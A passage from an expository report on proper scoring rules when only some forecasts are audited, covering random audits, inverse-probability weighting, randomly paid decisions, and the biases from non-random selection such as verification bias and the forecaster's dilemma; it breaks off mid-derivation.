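# Scoring only some predictions: random audits, inverse-probability weights and honest probability reports

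## Proper scores and the cost of finding out

A probability forecast states how likely something is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 20% chance that a published finding will hold up when another laboratory repeats the experiment. A dry day doesn't by itself make a meteorologist's 70% forecast of rain wrong, because about three in ten of her 70% forecasts should end in dry days. Statisticians therefore use a scoring rule, a formula that turns the stated probability and the outcome into points. Under a *proper* scoring rule, forecasters earn the most points on average by stating the probabilities they actually believe.

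Scoring rules need outcomes, which can be expensive to find out, so people who collect forecasts often score only a few. How they choose those few determines whether a forecaster who knows that most forecasts won't be scored still has a reason to be honest.

### The Brier reward

Take an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0). The forecaster believes it has probability p and reports a probability r. Nobody else can see p, which is why incentives matter. A scoring rule pays S(r, y), and the forecaster, going by its own belief, expects to receive

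p × S(r, 1) + (1 - p) × S(r, 0).

The rule is proper if, whatever p is, r = p maximizes this expectation, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. A rule that gives every report a score of zero is proper but not strictly proper, because a lie does as well as the truth. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a thesis on forming beliefs under practical constraints, uses "proper" to mean strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that most recent work treats scores as penalties, so lower is better. In this report, a higher score is always better.

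The best-known strictly proper rule comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that scoring schemes drew forecasters into "playing the system", since it was often easier to work out what a forecast would do to the score than to work out the weather. His remedy was to add up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened, over every category of outcome. A perfect forecast gets a penalty of 0 and the worst possible one gets 2. With only two categories, rain and no rain, the sum counts the same gap twice. Halving it and subtracting the result from 1 gives the Brier reward,

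1 - (y - r)^2,

which runs from 0 to 1. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, write it the same way.

Suppose the forecaster believes p = 0.7 and is wondering whether to say so, to round up to 0.9, or to claim certainty.

| Report r | Reward if the event happens | Reward if it does not | Expected reward at p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
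| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Overclaiming raises the score slightly if the event happens, from 0.91 to 0.99, but lowers it much more if the event does not happen, from 0.51 to 0.19.

Differentiating shows that no other report beats 0.7 either. The expected reward is 1 - p(1 - r)^2 - (1 - p)r^2, which multiplies out to 1 - p + 2pr - r^2. Its derivative with respect to r is 2(p - r), which is positive while r is below p, zero at r = p and negative beyond. A believer at 0.7 gains by raising any report lower than 0.7 and by lowering any report higher than it. The same expression also rearranges to

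1 - p(1 - p) - (r - p)^2.

The term p(1 - p) is the expected penalty due to the forecaster's own uncertainty, and the report does not affect it. The term (r - p)^2 is the expected penalty added by misreporting. Because the difference is squared, a small misreport adds very little. For example, reporting 0.71 instead of 0.70 adds 0.0001 on average.

The small penalty for misreporting matters once the forecaster has an outside stake, meaning anything it gains from its report other than the score. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, mention the "wet bias" of consumer weather forecasters, who may announce a 5% chance of rain as 25% because people dislike being surprised by rain. Under the Brier reward, that exaggeration lowers the expected score by 0.04 per forecast, a loss the forecaster might well accept to avoid annoying customers.

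A rule can look just as sensible and still reward dishonest reports. Neyman gives the example of a rule that rewards the forecaster with the probability it gave to whatever happened, which is r if the event happens and 1 - r if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects 0.7r + 0.3(1 - r), or 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest at r = 1. The expected reward is 0.58 for an honest report, 0.66 for a report of 0.9, and 0.70 for a report of 1. Under the Brier reward, a report of 1 also has an expected reward of 0.70, but the honest report has 0.79. Under the improper rule, anyone who thinks the event more likely than not should report 1 and anyone who thinks it less likely should report 0, so whoever collects the reports learns only whether each forecaster's probability is above or below one half.

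This rule is one minus the absolute error, a popular measure of accuracy. Roughgarden and Schrijvers noted in 2017 that the website FiveThirtyEight ranked pollsters mainly by absolute error, though the parallel is loose because pollsters report vote shares, not the probability of an event. In their worked example, one expert believes an event is 49% likely and another is certain of it. If their standing depends on absolute error, the first reports 0% and the second reports 100%. These reports average 50%, while honest ones would have averaged about 75%.

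### Why most predictions go unscored

Brier tried his score on rain forecasts for six-hour periods, where the outcome arrived within hours and could be checked by reading a rain gauge. Few other fields have outcomes that are so quick and easy to check.

Finding out whether a prediction was right sometimes takes a lot of expert time. GDPval is OpenAI's collection of work tasks from 44 occupations, on which professionals compare unlabeled work from a model and a human expert. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) report that one comparison took over an hour on average. They gathered nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, so grading a single model took at least roughly 2,000 hours of professional time. They also trained an automatic grader that is faster and cheaper than the experts. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts.

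Science has the same problem on a larger scale. In *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), Anna Dreber asked researchers to forecast whether 3,000 experimental claims from the social and behavioural sciences would replicate, meaning that a new test would give the same result. An independent team would pick about 200 of them at random for testing. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025) justifies such forecasts on the grounds that replications are costly and nobody can replicate everything. People therefore turn to forecasts when claims are expensive to test, which makes the forecasts expensive to check too.

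Spending more money does not always reveal the outcome. Replication Markets was part of SCORE, a research programme on the credibility of published findings. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that when SCORE researchers wanted to rerun the original analyses, they found data available for only 24% of 600 papers. Many everyday outcomes also leave no record. A doctor who gives a cough an 80% chance of clearing within a week usually never hears whether it did. A language model in daily use produces far more answers than any staff could read, let alone grade.

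In the extreme case, nobody can learn the answer in time, as with how much the Earth will warm over the 21st century. Neyman describes methods that reward people by comparing their reports with other people's, without using the outcome. One of them, peer prediction, suits an instructor who has too much homework to mark and has the students mark each other's. Scoring a subset is for cases where somebody could find out the truth about any one prediction but doesn't have the resources to do so for all of them. The instructor could also use this approach by marking a few pieces of homework herself.

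### What the score is for

People use scores to reward forecasters, to evaluate them, and to train models. The harm from a missing score depends on its purpose.

When the score is a reward, forecasters have an incentive to be honest if the honest report has the highest expected payment when they make it, even if any single payment depends heavily on luck. Witkowski and colleagues remark that paying people by their scores is rare outside experimental laboratories. Organisers mostly run competitions and give prizes to the top scorer, which undermines the incentive to report honestly even when the scoring rule is proper. Suppose one forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and her only rival believes and reports 90%. If she reports 0.8, she comes first only when the event fails to happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports something above 0.9, she comes first whenever it happens,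 which she thinks has an 80% chance.

A forecaster's skill is usually measured by averaging scores over many predictions. Brier's ten sample forecasts average 0.905 on the Brier reward (0.19 on his own scale). Someone who knew only that it would rain on three of the ten occasions, and said 30% every time, would have averaged 0.79. The Center for Open Science used the same idea in a public contest to predict replications by algorithm. Reporting 0.5 every time, with no knowledge of the claims, gives an average squared error of 0.25, or a Brier reward of 0.75. None of ten teams beat that on 132 claims in the first round, but the best model from each of 15 teams did in the second. Measuring skill this way requires the scored predictions to be representative of the unscored ones. In the third round, 41 of 46 claims had completed replications, and the other five matter only if the teams would have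 done noticeably better or worse on them. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that different proper rules can also rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is.

Training uses the score in another way. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters so that outputs which earned a high reward become more likely. The usual reward for teaching a language model to reason is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, argue that this encourages confident guessing, because a lucky guess earns as much as knowledge does and a wrong answer costs no more than declining to answer. They had the model state a confidence r with each answer and subtracted the squared error of that confidence from the reward. With y = 1 for a correct answer, the total is

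y - (y - r)^2.

If the answer has probability p of being right and the stated confidence r equals p, the expected total is p - p(1 - p), which is p^2. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and state an accurate confidence. The Brier reward alone would not encourage this policy, because a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero would earn the maximum reward.

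Damani and colleagues tested the method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. The average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 0.37 with the right-or-wrong reward and 0.03 with theirs, while accuracy was nearly the same (63.0% against 62.1%). *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) and *RL-ARC* (2026) build on the same combination. On HotpotQA, a program could grade every answer by matching it against a stored one. When there is no stored answer, a person has to grade the output, and most outputs go ungraded.

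### The audited subset

An audit, or spot check, means finding out the outcome of one prediction, or the grade of one answer, to score it. The variable A equals 1 if the prediction is audited and 0 if it is not. The selection probability q is the chance that A = 1. When q is the same for every prediction, it is also the audit rate. Replication Markets planned to test about 200 of 3,000 claims, an audit rate of about one in 15.

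Actual audits can depart from the plan. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner and colleagues, 2026) reports SCORE's replications. The team drew papers and claims at random, but feasibility, resources and the availability of suitable researchers then limited which replications anyone attempted. Replicators finished work on 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers (11%), including 58 of 369 in psychology (16%) and 13 of 172 in education (under 8%). A forecaster who knew these fields could have guessed that a prediction about psychology was more likely to be tested than one about education.

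Under the simplest scheme an unaudited prediction earns nothing, and the forecaster receives

A × [1 - (y - r)^2].

The earlier calculation, which showed that a forecaster who believes 0.7 does best to report 0.7, averaged over y alone. Now the forecaster must average over A and y together. The auditor might choose predictions at random, or might check the most confident reports first, so that r affects q. Failures might come to light more often than successes, so that A depends on y. Or the forecaster might know in advance which predictions anyone will check. What must be true of A for r = p to remain the best report for every p?

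## Why purely random audits keep honesty optimal

Suppose the auditor waits until the forecaster has committed to a report, then rolls a twenty-sided die and looks up the outcome only if the die lands on 1. Neither the report nor the event can affect the die, so A is independent of both r and y. This independence is enough to keep r = p the best report, whether the audit rate is 90%, 5% or one in a million.

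### The proof

Let an unaudited prediction earn a fixed amount c, which can be zero. The forecaster then receives

A × S(r, y) + (1 - A) × c.

To work out what this is worth, the forecaster averages over the event and the die together. The event happens and gets an audit with probability p × q, because the die lands on 1 just as often whether or not the event happens. It fails to happen and gets an audit with probability (1 - p) × q. With the remaining probability, 1 - q, there is no audit. Adding up the cases gives

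q × [p × S(r, 1) + (1 - p) × S(r, 0)] + (1 - q) × c.

The square brackets hold the expected score the forecaster would face if the auditor checked everything, and the report r appears nowhere else. Multiplying that score by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change which report maximizes it, so under a strictly proper rule r = p is still the only best report. With the Brier reward, the derivative worked out earlier, 2(p - r), becomes 2q(p - r), which is still zero only at r = p. If q is zero, every report earns c, so the forecaster has no incentive to report honestly.

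We could take q outside the brackets because audits are independent of the outcome. If audits were more likely when the event happened, S(r, 1) and S(r, 0) would have different multipliers, and the honest report might no longer have the highest expected score. Witkowski and colleagues give a similar example from contests that award one prize by lottery. An organiser might set each forecaster's chance of winning by dividing her score by the sum of everyone's scores. But that sum can differ between the two outcomes, which gives forecasters a reason to move their reports towards the less likely one. Adding or subtracting an amount keeps honesty optimal, even if the amount depends on the outcome or on other people's reports, as long as the forecaster's own report can't change it.

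Economists already use a version of this scheme in the laboratory. *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy's lectures on designing experiments, describes a coin flip that decides how to reward a subject for stating a probability. On heads, the Brier reward sets her chance of winning $8. On tails, she has a 30% chance of winning $8 whatever she reported. This is an audit with q = 0.5 and a fixed reward when no audit occurs, and honest reporting is still optimal.

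The proof deals with one prediction at a time, so q can differ between predictions. An auditor could check 16% of forecasts about psychology and 8% of forecasts about education, and announce both rates in advance, without giving anyone a reason to lie. Every prediction must have a selection probability above zero, a condition statisticians call positivity. The auditor can also draw a fixed number of predictions, such as 200 out of 3,000. Picking one then makes the others slightly less likely to be picked, but each still has a one in 15 chance overall, and the expected total reward is still the sum of the individual expected rewards.

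### What a low audit rate changes

The best report stays where it was, but the penalty for missing it shrinks. The average cost of a misreport falls from (r - p)^2 to q × (r - p)^2. For a forecaster who believes 0.7 and is tempted to say 0.9, with nothing paid for unaudited predictions, the expected rewards are:

| Report | Everything scored (q = 1) | One in 20 scored (q = 0.05) | One in 20 scored, scores multiplied by 20 |
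|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.79 | 0.0395 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 (exaggerated) | 0.75 | 0.0375 | 0.75 |
| Loss from exaggerating | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.04 |

The last column uses inverse-probability weighting, in which the auditor multiplies each audited score by 1/q and counts unaudited predictions as zero. The 1/q in the payment cancels the q in the expected reward, which restores the full penalty. The honest forecaster now usually receives nothing, but when she is audited, she receives 18.2 if the event happened and 10.2 if it did not.

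The weighting keeps the average total cost the same but concentrates the money on fewer predictions. *Help forecast study replication in this social science*, a recruitment notice for Replication Markets, offered over $100,000 in prizes for forecasts on 3,000 claims. If an organiser had $100,000 to spend on accuracy alone, scoring every claim would leave about $33 per claim, while scoring 200 would leave $500, or 15 times as much.

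### What the proof takes for granted

The payment c for unaudited predictions must not depend on the report, or forecasters may gain by exaggerating. Suppose an organiser thinks it unfair to pay nothing for unaudited work and instead pays what an honest forecaster with that report would expect to earn, 1 - r(1 - r). A forecaster who believes 0.7 and reports it then earns 0.79 on average, audited or not. If the same forecaster reports 1, they earn 1.00 when unaudited and expect 0.70 when audited. With q = 0.05, their expected payment is 0.95 × 1.00 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.985, so they do better by claiming certainty.

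The forecaster also must not know which predictions the auditor will check. If a weather office announces that it will score only Tuesday's forecasts, it audits one forecast in seven overall, but the forecaster knows that the chance of an audit is 100% on Tuesdays and zero on every other day. On those other days, she can report 50% without looking at a chart, and her score won't change.

The simplest way to keep forecasters from knowing which predictions will be scored is to draw the sample after they have reported. A list drawn earlier and kept secret works equally well in theory, but it could leak. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) sets out a plan for Replication Markets in which a separate team chose which claims to test and did not tell the team collecting the forecasts. Forecasters also need assurance that the draw is random, because an auditor who draws in private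 could look at the reports and pick the ones she distrusts. A public source of random numbers provides that assurance, since anyone can check it afterwards.

In the forecaster's calculation, q is her own estimate of the chance of an audit. If the official rate is 5% but she thinks the real rate is 0.1%, she expects exaggerating from 0.7 to 0.9 to worsen her score by only 0.00004. If she thinks nobody will ever check, she expects it to have no effect. Organisers can lose credibility through no fault of their own. Gordon reports that the COVID-19 pandemic delayed the replications meant to test the Replication Markets forecasts, so his thesis had no results to compare them with. A forecaster who expects such delays to end in cancellation will act on a lower q than the announced rate.

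Finally, the score has to be the forecaster's only reward that depends on her report. Suppose she believes 0.7, but a client offers her a bonus worth 0.01 for saying 0.9. If every prediction is scored, saying 0.9 lowers her expected score by 0.04, so she stays honest. If only 5% are audited and the scores aren't weighted, she loses only 0.002 and takes the bonus. Contest prizes are a common outside reward, and Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, find them in tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus.

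They also describe an incentive that arises when forecasters choose their own questions. A forecaster who wants a high average score, and has averaged a Brier reward of 0.84 so far, should skip every question where she believes the probability is between 20% and 80%. An honest report of 50%, for example, would earn 0.75 and lower her average. Random audits can't fix this, because the auditor can draw only from the predictions people chose to make. The proof assumes that the list of predictions is already fixed.

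### Risk-averse forecasters

So far the forecaster has cared only about the average reward. Most people would also rather have a safe $50 than an even chance of $100. Economists usually model this by letting the forecaster maximize the expected value of a utility function u, which rises more slowly as the payment grows. For a single prediction, the quantity to maximize under random audits is then

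q × [p × u(S(r, 1)) + (1 - p) × u(S(r, 0))] + (1 - q) × u(c).

The forecaster's best report is the same whether an audit is random or certain, so random selection introduces no new distortion.

That report might still not be her belief, because risk aversion distorts the Brier reward even when every prediction gets a score. If a forecaster believes 0.7 and her utility is the square root of the payment, her best report is about 0.65, whether q is 1 or 0.05, since moving towards one half narrows the gap between her good and bad results. Multiplying the scores by 1/q, however, changes the amounts inside u and can make risk aversion more of a problem.

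One remedy is to pay in chances of winning a prize, as in the coin-flip example. A forecaster either wins $8 or doesn't, so everyone who wants the $8 should maximize the probability of winning it. At an audit rate of 5%, with no prize for unaudited predictions, an honest forecaster who believes the event has a probability of 0.7 has a 3.95% chance of winning. The remedy relies on people combining their own uncertainty about the event with the stated odds of the lottery as if both were ordinary probabilities. Healy describes the experimental evidence on this as mostly negative, although experiments with scoring rules have had more favorable results.

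### Paying for one decision at random

Experimental economists came to random audits through a different problem. They often ask a subject to make many choices and want each one to show what she prefers. Leonard Savage illustrated the difficulty in 1954 with a hot man who would most like a swim, then a shower, then a glass of beer. Once the man has chosen the swim and is going to get it, a choice between the shower and the beer no longer shows which he prefers on its own, because he is choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. Savage's solution, which he credited to W. Allen Wallis, was to have the man rank all three, draw two at random, and give him whichever of the two he had ranked higher. Healy notes that this works only if the man thinks every pair has some chance of being drawn, which is the positivity condition.

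Paying for everything can also reward hedging. In one of Healy's examples, two players each choose one of two actions, and both get $1 if their choices match. Each player also guesses what the other will do, for another $1 if the guess is right. A player who acts on her honest guess gets $2 if she is right and nothing if she is wrong. If she plays one action and guesses the other, she gets $1 for certain. A cautious player might prefer that, and the experimenter would record a false belief. If a coin flip decides which of the two tasks to pay, hedging gives her an even chance of $1 instead of a guarantee.

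*Incentives in Experiments* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2018) gives the general theory. It shows that paying for one decision, chosen by rolling a die, gives people a reason to choose truthfully in all of them. It assumes only statewise monotonicity, which means that people prefer one option to another if it gives them something at least as good on every roll and something better on at least one. Suppose a subject lies only in decision 2. If the die picks decision 2, she gets something she likes less than what the truth would have given her. If it picks any other decision, her payment is the same as if she had told the truth. By statewise monotonicity, she therefore prefers to tell the truth.

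They also prove that, with no further assumptions, this is essentially the only method that works. In most experiments, the only addition it allows is a fixed payment on some rolls of the die, regardless of what the subject chose. The theory applies to forecasts because each report r is a choice of a bet that pays 1 - (1 - r)^2 if the event happens and 1 - r^2 if it does not. The forecaster receives the bet's payoff if her prediction is audited and the fixed payment if it is not. Under the theorem, she makes the same report as she would if an audit were certain. Whether that report equals her belief depends on the scoring rule and her attitude to risk.

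Azrieli and colleagues also justify paying for everything, but under a different assumption, which is that a person prefers getting her favourite from every decision to any other bundle. A forecaster who cares only about her average total meets this assumption, so full scoring also keeps her honest, but the assumption fails if she wants to hedge. Experimenters use both methods. Healy counts 59 published experiments as of 2011, of which 32 had more than one task. Of those 32, 18 paid for all the tasks, eight paid for one at random and four paid for several at random.

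The main objection to random payment concerns people whose choices do not fit expected utility. Healy illustrates it with a lottery that pays $3 or nothing with equal chances. A subject who values the lottery at more than $1 but less than $2 chooses between the lottery and $1, and then between the lottery and $2. The experimenter pays for one of the two choices at random. If she chooses truthfully, she has a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of $2 and a 25% chance of $3. If she lies and takes the $1, she has even chances of $1 and $2. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst result may prefer to lie, because lying removes the chance of getting nothing. Even an unweighted random audit could change the best report for such a forecaster.

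This can happen only if she merges the die roll and the lottery into one large gamble. Someone who considers each choice as though it were the one that counted has no reason to lie. Healy looks for people at risk in a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy, in which subjects put a value on $2 bets on the colour of a ball from each of four urns. One urn held known numbers of red and black balls, one held unknown numbers, and two had contents chosen by a further lottery. The people at risk are those who both merge the two stages of a lottery and value the unknown urn differently from the known one, and they made up 1% of the subjects. Another 77% valued the two urns differently but did not merge the stages, 16% merged the stages but valued the two urns equally, and 6% did neither. The 1% figure is reassuring, although Halevy paid for all four bets, which could itself have encouraged hedging.

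To test directly whether random payment distorts answers, Healy recommends showing everyone the same choices, telling one group in advance which choice will count for payment, and picking it at random for the other group. A simpler test would compare subjects who face one choice with subjects who face two and are paid for one at random. If those groups differed on the choice they share, random payment could have distorted the answers, but seeing another choice could also have changed what people wanted.

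In *Separated Decisions*, Brown and Healy tested random payment on a type of list economists use to measure attitudes to risk, where each row offers a choice between two options. Subjects chose truthfully when the experimenters showed the rows separately, but not when they showed them together. The experiment tested choices between lotteries, not probability reports, but organisers can still take the easy precaution of showing forecasters one question at a time.

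A related problem arises when earlier answers determine later questions. Suppose a subject prefers a to b and b to c. The experimenter asks for her favourite of the three, then her favourite of the remaining two, and gives her the item she named in one of the two answers, chosen at random. If both answers are equally likely to be chosen, she has the same chance of getting a whether she names a then b, or b then a. If the second answer is more likely to be chosen, she does better to name b first and a second. An auditor who uses early reports to choose later questions could create the same problem.

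### A forecasting trial with a random draw

Forecasting projects that score a random subset of predictions and document how they drew it are hard to find. Replication Markets does not clearly qualify, because practical limits affected which claims SCORE could test.

A small trial on the forecasting platform Foretold is a cleaner example. *Part 2 Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes how the organisers asked people to predict the conclusions of Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in nonfiction books. She took ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialization in Europe. Forecasters predicted how accurate she would judge each claim to be after about 45 minutes of research. After they had made their predictions, she used a random number generator to pick eight of the ten claims, which she researched for six hours in total.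 The forecasters did not know which claims she would pick, so they had a reason to try on all of them.

The audit rate q was therefore 80%, which gives a 1/q weight of 1.25. The organisers note that the judge could assess ten claims while forecasters predicted 100, but the rewards would then have to rise in proportion, with a weight of 10. For a larger version, they also suggest using a public source of random numbers for the draw.

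The forecasts from the main group of 19 people, whom the organisers recruited largely through forecasting circles, were quite good. Their average forecast scored about as well as a forecast of 70% for an event that then happens, while Van Nostrand's own three-minute guesses scored about as badly as a forecast of 5% for such an event. But counting the value of everyone's time, a group forecast on one claim cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly.

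The trial met the conditions on the random draw better than the conditions on pay. Forecasters earned a base sum plus an amount that depended on how far they beat the group's combined forecast. Subtracting other people's scores is harmless, but if the combined forecast included a forecaster's own report, she could affect the amount subtracted from her score. The organisers also doubled the payments after seeing the results, because the original scheme had turned out too harsh. Van Nostrand read the forecasters' sources and arguments, with their probabilities and opinions removed, before she reached her verdicts. A persuasive comment could therefore have moved her verdict towards the forecast, and choosing the claims at random would not have prevented this.

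Because the trial scored eight of ten claims, the expected penalty for exaggerating was still 80% of the full penalty. The trial is therefore weak evidence of how people behave when the auditor checks one prediction in 20 and the expected penalty, without weighting, falls to a twentieth.

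## What forecasters report when selection is not random

Outcomes are rarely revealed at random. Surgeons take biopsies mainly from patients with worrying scans, banks see repayments only from people they lent to, and newspapers dig out old forecasts after a disaster. In such cases, the fact that a prediction is scored is evidence about the outcome. A forecaster who wants a high score should use that evidence, so her best report may differ from her belief.

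### The belief given being scored

Let a1 be the chance of an audit if the event happens and a0 the chance if it does not, both as the forecaster sees them. Suppose for now that neither depends on her report. If unaudited predictions earn nothing, she expects

p × a1 × S(r, 1) + (1 - p) × a0 × S(r, 0).

Her overall chance of an audit is p × a1 + (1 - p) × a0. Dividing by it doesn't change which report is best, because it doesn't contain r. After the division, the multipliers of the two scores add up to one, so she faces the same problem as someone under full scoring who believes the probability is

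p × a1 / (p × a1 + (1 - p) × a0).

By Bayes' rule, this is the probability that the event happens *given that the prediction is scored*. A strictly proper rule without weights therefore elicits this probability, whatever p is. Paying a fixed amount c for unaudited predictions makes no difference, because the forecaster's report can't change how often she receives it.

The result is easier to use when written in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Selection multiplies the forecaster's odds by a1/a0, so only the ratio of the two audit rates matters. Rates of 90% and 30% distort her report as much as rates of 9% and 3%.

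| Belief p | Best report if a1 = a0 | If a1 is 3 times a0 | If a1 is 10 times a0 | If a0 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1 |

### Selection on what the forecaster knows

The two rates, a1 and a0, can be equal even when the auditor tests some kinds of predictions more often than others. In the earlier example, the auditor tests 16% of psychology claims and 8% of education claims. A forecaster who knows a claim's field has already used it to form her belief, and the auditor draws at random within each field, so a1 = a0. Honest reports remain optimal without weights as long as the forecaster knows everything the auditor selects on and every prediction has some chance of an audit.

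Her average score can still mislead. Suppose she believes the probability is 0.9 on half of her questions, the easier ones, and 0.5 on the rest, the toss-ups. If she reports honestly, she will average 0.91 on the easier questions and 0.75 on the toss-ups, or 0.83 overall. If the auditor checks 20% of the easier questions and 5% of the toss-ups, her audited predictions will average about 0.88. She has no reason to lie, but she looks more skilled than she is. Weighting each audited score by 1/q corrects the average.

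### Selection on what the forecaster cannot see

The forecaster loses this protection when the auditor selects cases using information that predicts the outcome and that she doesn't have. Suppose the event happens in 80% of one half of the cases and 20% of the other half, and she can't tell which half a case belongs to. Her honest report is 0.5 every time. The auditor checks 10% of the high-rate cases and 2% of the low-rate ones, which is 6% of all cases. Cases that are audited and in which the event happens make up 4.2% of all cases. The event therefore happens in 70% of audited cases, so she scores best by reporting 0.70.

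If she reports 0.70, her average Brier reward on audited cases rises from 0.75 to 0.79, while her average over all cases falls from 0.75 to 0.71. Even without trying to game the score, a person who learns from the feedback, or a model trained on the audited scores, will drift to 0.70 because the event happens in 70% of audited cases.

Medicine has a long record of this problem. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical cancer-screening programme with 500 patients:

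| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Of the 115 patients with a biopsy, 55 had cancer, or 48%. If patients without a biopsy have cancer as often as biopsied patients with the same scan result, then about 67 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and 50 of the 400 with normal scans have cancer, for a total of 117 of 500, or 23%. When only biopsied patients count toward the score, a forecaster who hasn't seen the scans does best to report 48% for every patient. One who has seen them does best to give the honest answers, 67% after an abnormal scan and 12.5% after a normal one.

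Medical researchers call this distortion verification bias, and they worry mainly about how it affects ratings of the test itself. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears. Among the biopsied patients, the scan has a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. The corrected figures are 57% and 91%. A hospital that relied on the biopsies alone would think the scan rarely misses a cancer, when it misses more than four in ten. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of statistical methods, describes the same overestimate of sensitivity and underestimate of specificity whenever doctors verify positive results more often than negative ones and researchers leave out the unverified patients.

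Many researchers have missed verification bias in their own data. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* gives the example of the exercise stress test for heart disease, where most patients who test positive have their arteries imaged and most who test negative do not. It cites reviews that found this bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals and in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease.

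The corrected figures can also depend on very few people. In the screening example, each biopsied patient with a normal scan stands for ten. The corrected sensitivity would have been 77% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none.

Courts and banks produce the same kind of data. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues describe how a court finds out whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases him. Judges may also notice things that aren't in the file. If they use this information well, the defendants they release are safer than the ones they detain with identical files. A model trained only on the files and outcomes of released defendants will then underestimate the risk for all defendants with those files. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention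 Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that tests of loan models on existing data measure squared error only among people who received loans. One minus that error is the average Brier reward on audited cases, and this average rose in the example above when the forecasts got worse.

### Selection on the outcome

In the screening example, showing the forecaster the scans removed the distortion. When the outcome determines who gets an audit, no information available to the forecaster can remove it. Suppose a doctor believes an infection has a 30% chance of coming back. Patients return to the clinic 90% of the time if it does and 30% of the time if it doesn't. The doctor can then expect 27% of such forecasts to be scored after the infection comes back and 21% after it doesn't. The best report is 0.27/0.48, or about 0.56.

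A clinic that knew both rates could divide the doctor's reported odds by three and recover 0.30. But this works only if the doctor has made the full adjustment. If he had honestly said 0.30, the same calculation would turn his report into 0.125.

In the extreme case, people look up a forecast only when the event happens, and then a forecaster's best report is always a probability of 1. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) argue in *Forecaster's Dilemma* that the public treats forecasters roughly this way. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, economists who had predicted it gained a reputation for superior foresight, with little attention to how often they had predicted crises that never came. After an earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, in 2009, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's supreme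 court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld the official's reduced sentence. A seismologist who expects such a trial after every deadly earthquake, and no penalty for a false alarm, has a strong reason to keep issuing warnings.

Lerch and colleagues simulated the problem with 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and random noise with twice the variance. One forecaster knew the predictable part and reported it. Another always reported the long-run average of zero. The third, whom they call the extremist, also knew the predictable part but always added 2.5 to it. The table gives each forecaster's mean squared error, where lower is better.

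| Forecaster | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always reports the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist's error over all the outcomes is about ten times the best forecaster's, yet the extremist ranks first when only the highest 5% of outcomes are scored. Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal when the forecasters gave full probability distributions and the scoring rule was proper. The reversal disappeared when most of the variation was predictable. Judging forecasters by disasters is therefore most misleading in fields where disasters are hard to predict.

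The bias appears even if nobody tries to exploit it. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, and people then ask whether the demand forecast was any good. Even a good forecast will tend to look too low on such days, because unexpectedly high demand is part of the reason the strawberries ran out.

Someone who cares mostly about extreme events can put more emphasis on them without rewarding alarmism by choosing questions by importance and then scoring them every time. For example, an organiser could ask for the probability that a river will rise above each of several dangerous levels, and apply the Brier reward on dry days as well as wet ones. The organiser would then have to measure the river on quiet days too. Lerch and colleagues tested such a rule on their three forecasters, and the extremist again ranked last.

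Sorting predictions by the forecast is safer than sorting them by the outcome. An organiser can collect all the reports of 70% and check whether about 70% of those events happened, because an honest and well-informed forecaster should pass that test at every probability level. But the test relies on reports that were already submitted, and if the organiser announces beforehand that some reports are more likely to be audited, forecasters can adjust what they report in response.

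### Selection on the report

Suppose an auditor thinks that higher probabilities deserve more scrutiny and sets the selection probability equal to the report, so that q = r. The formula for the belief given being scored no longer gives the best report, because r now affects the chance of an audit as well as the score. With nothing paid for unaudited predictions, the expected Brier reward is

r × [1 - p(1 - p) - (r - p)^2].

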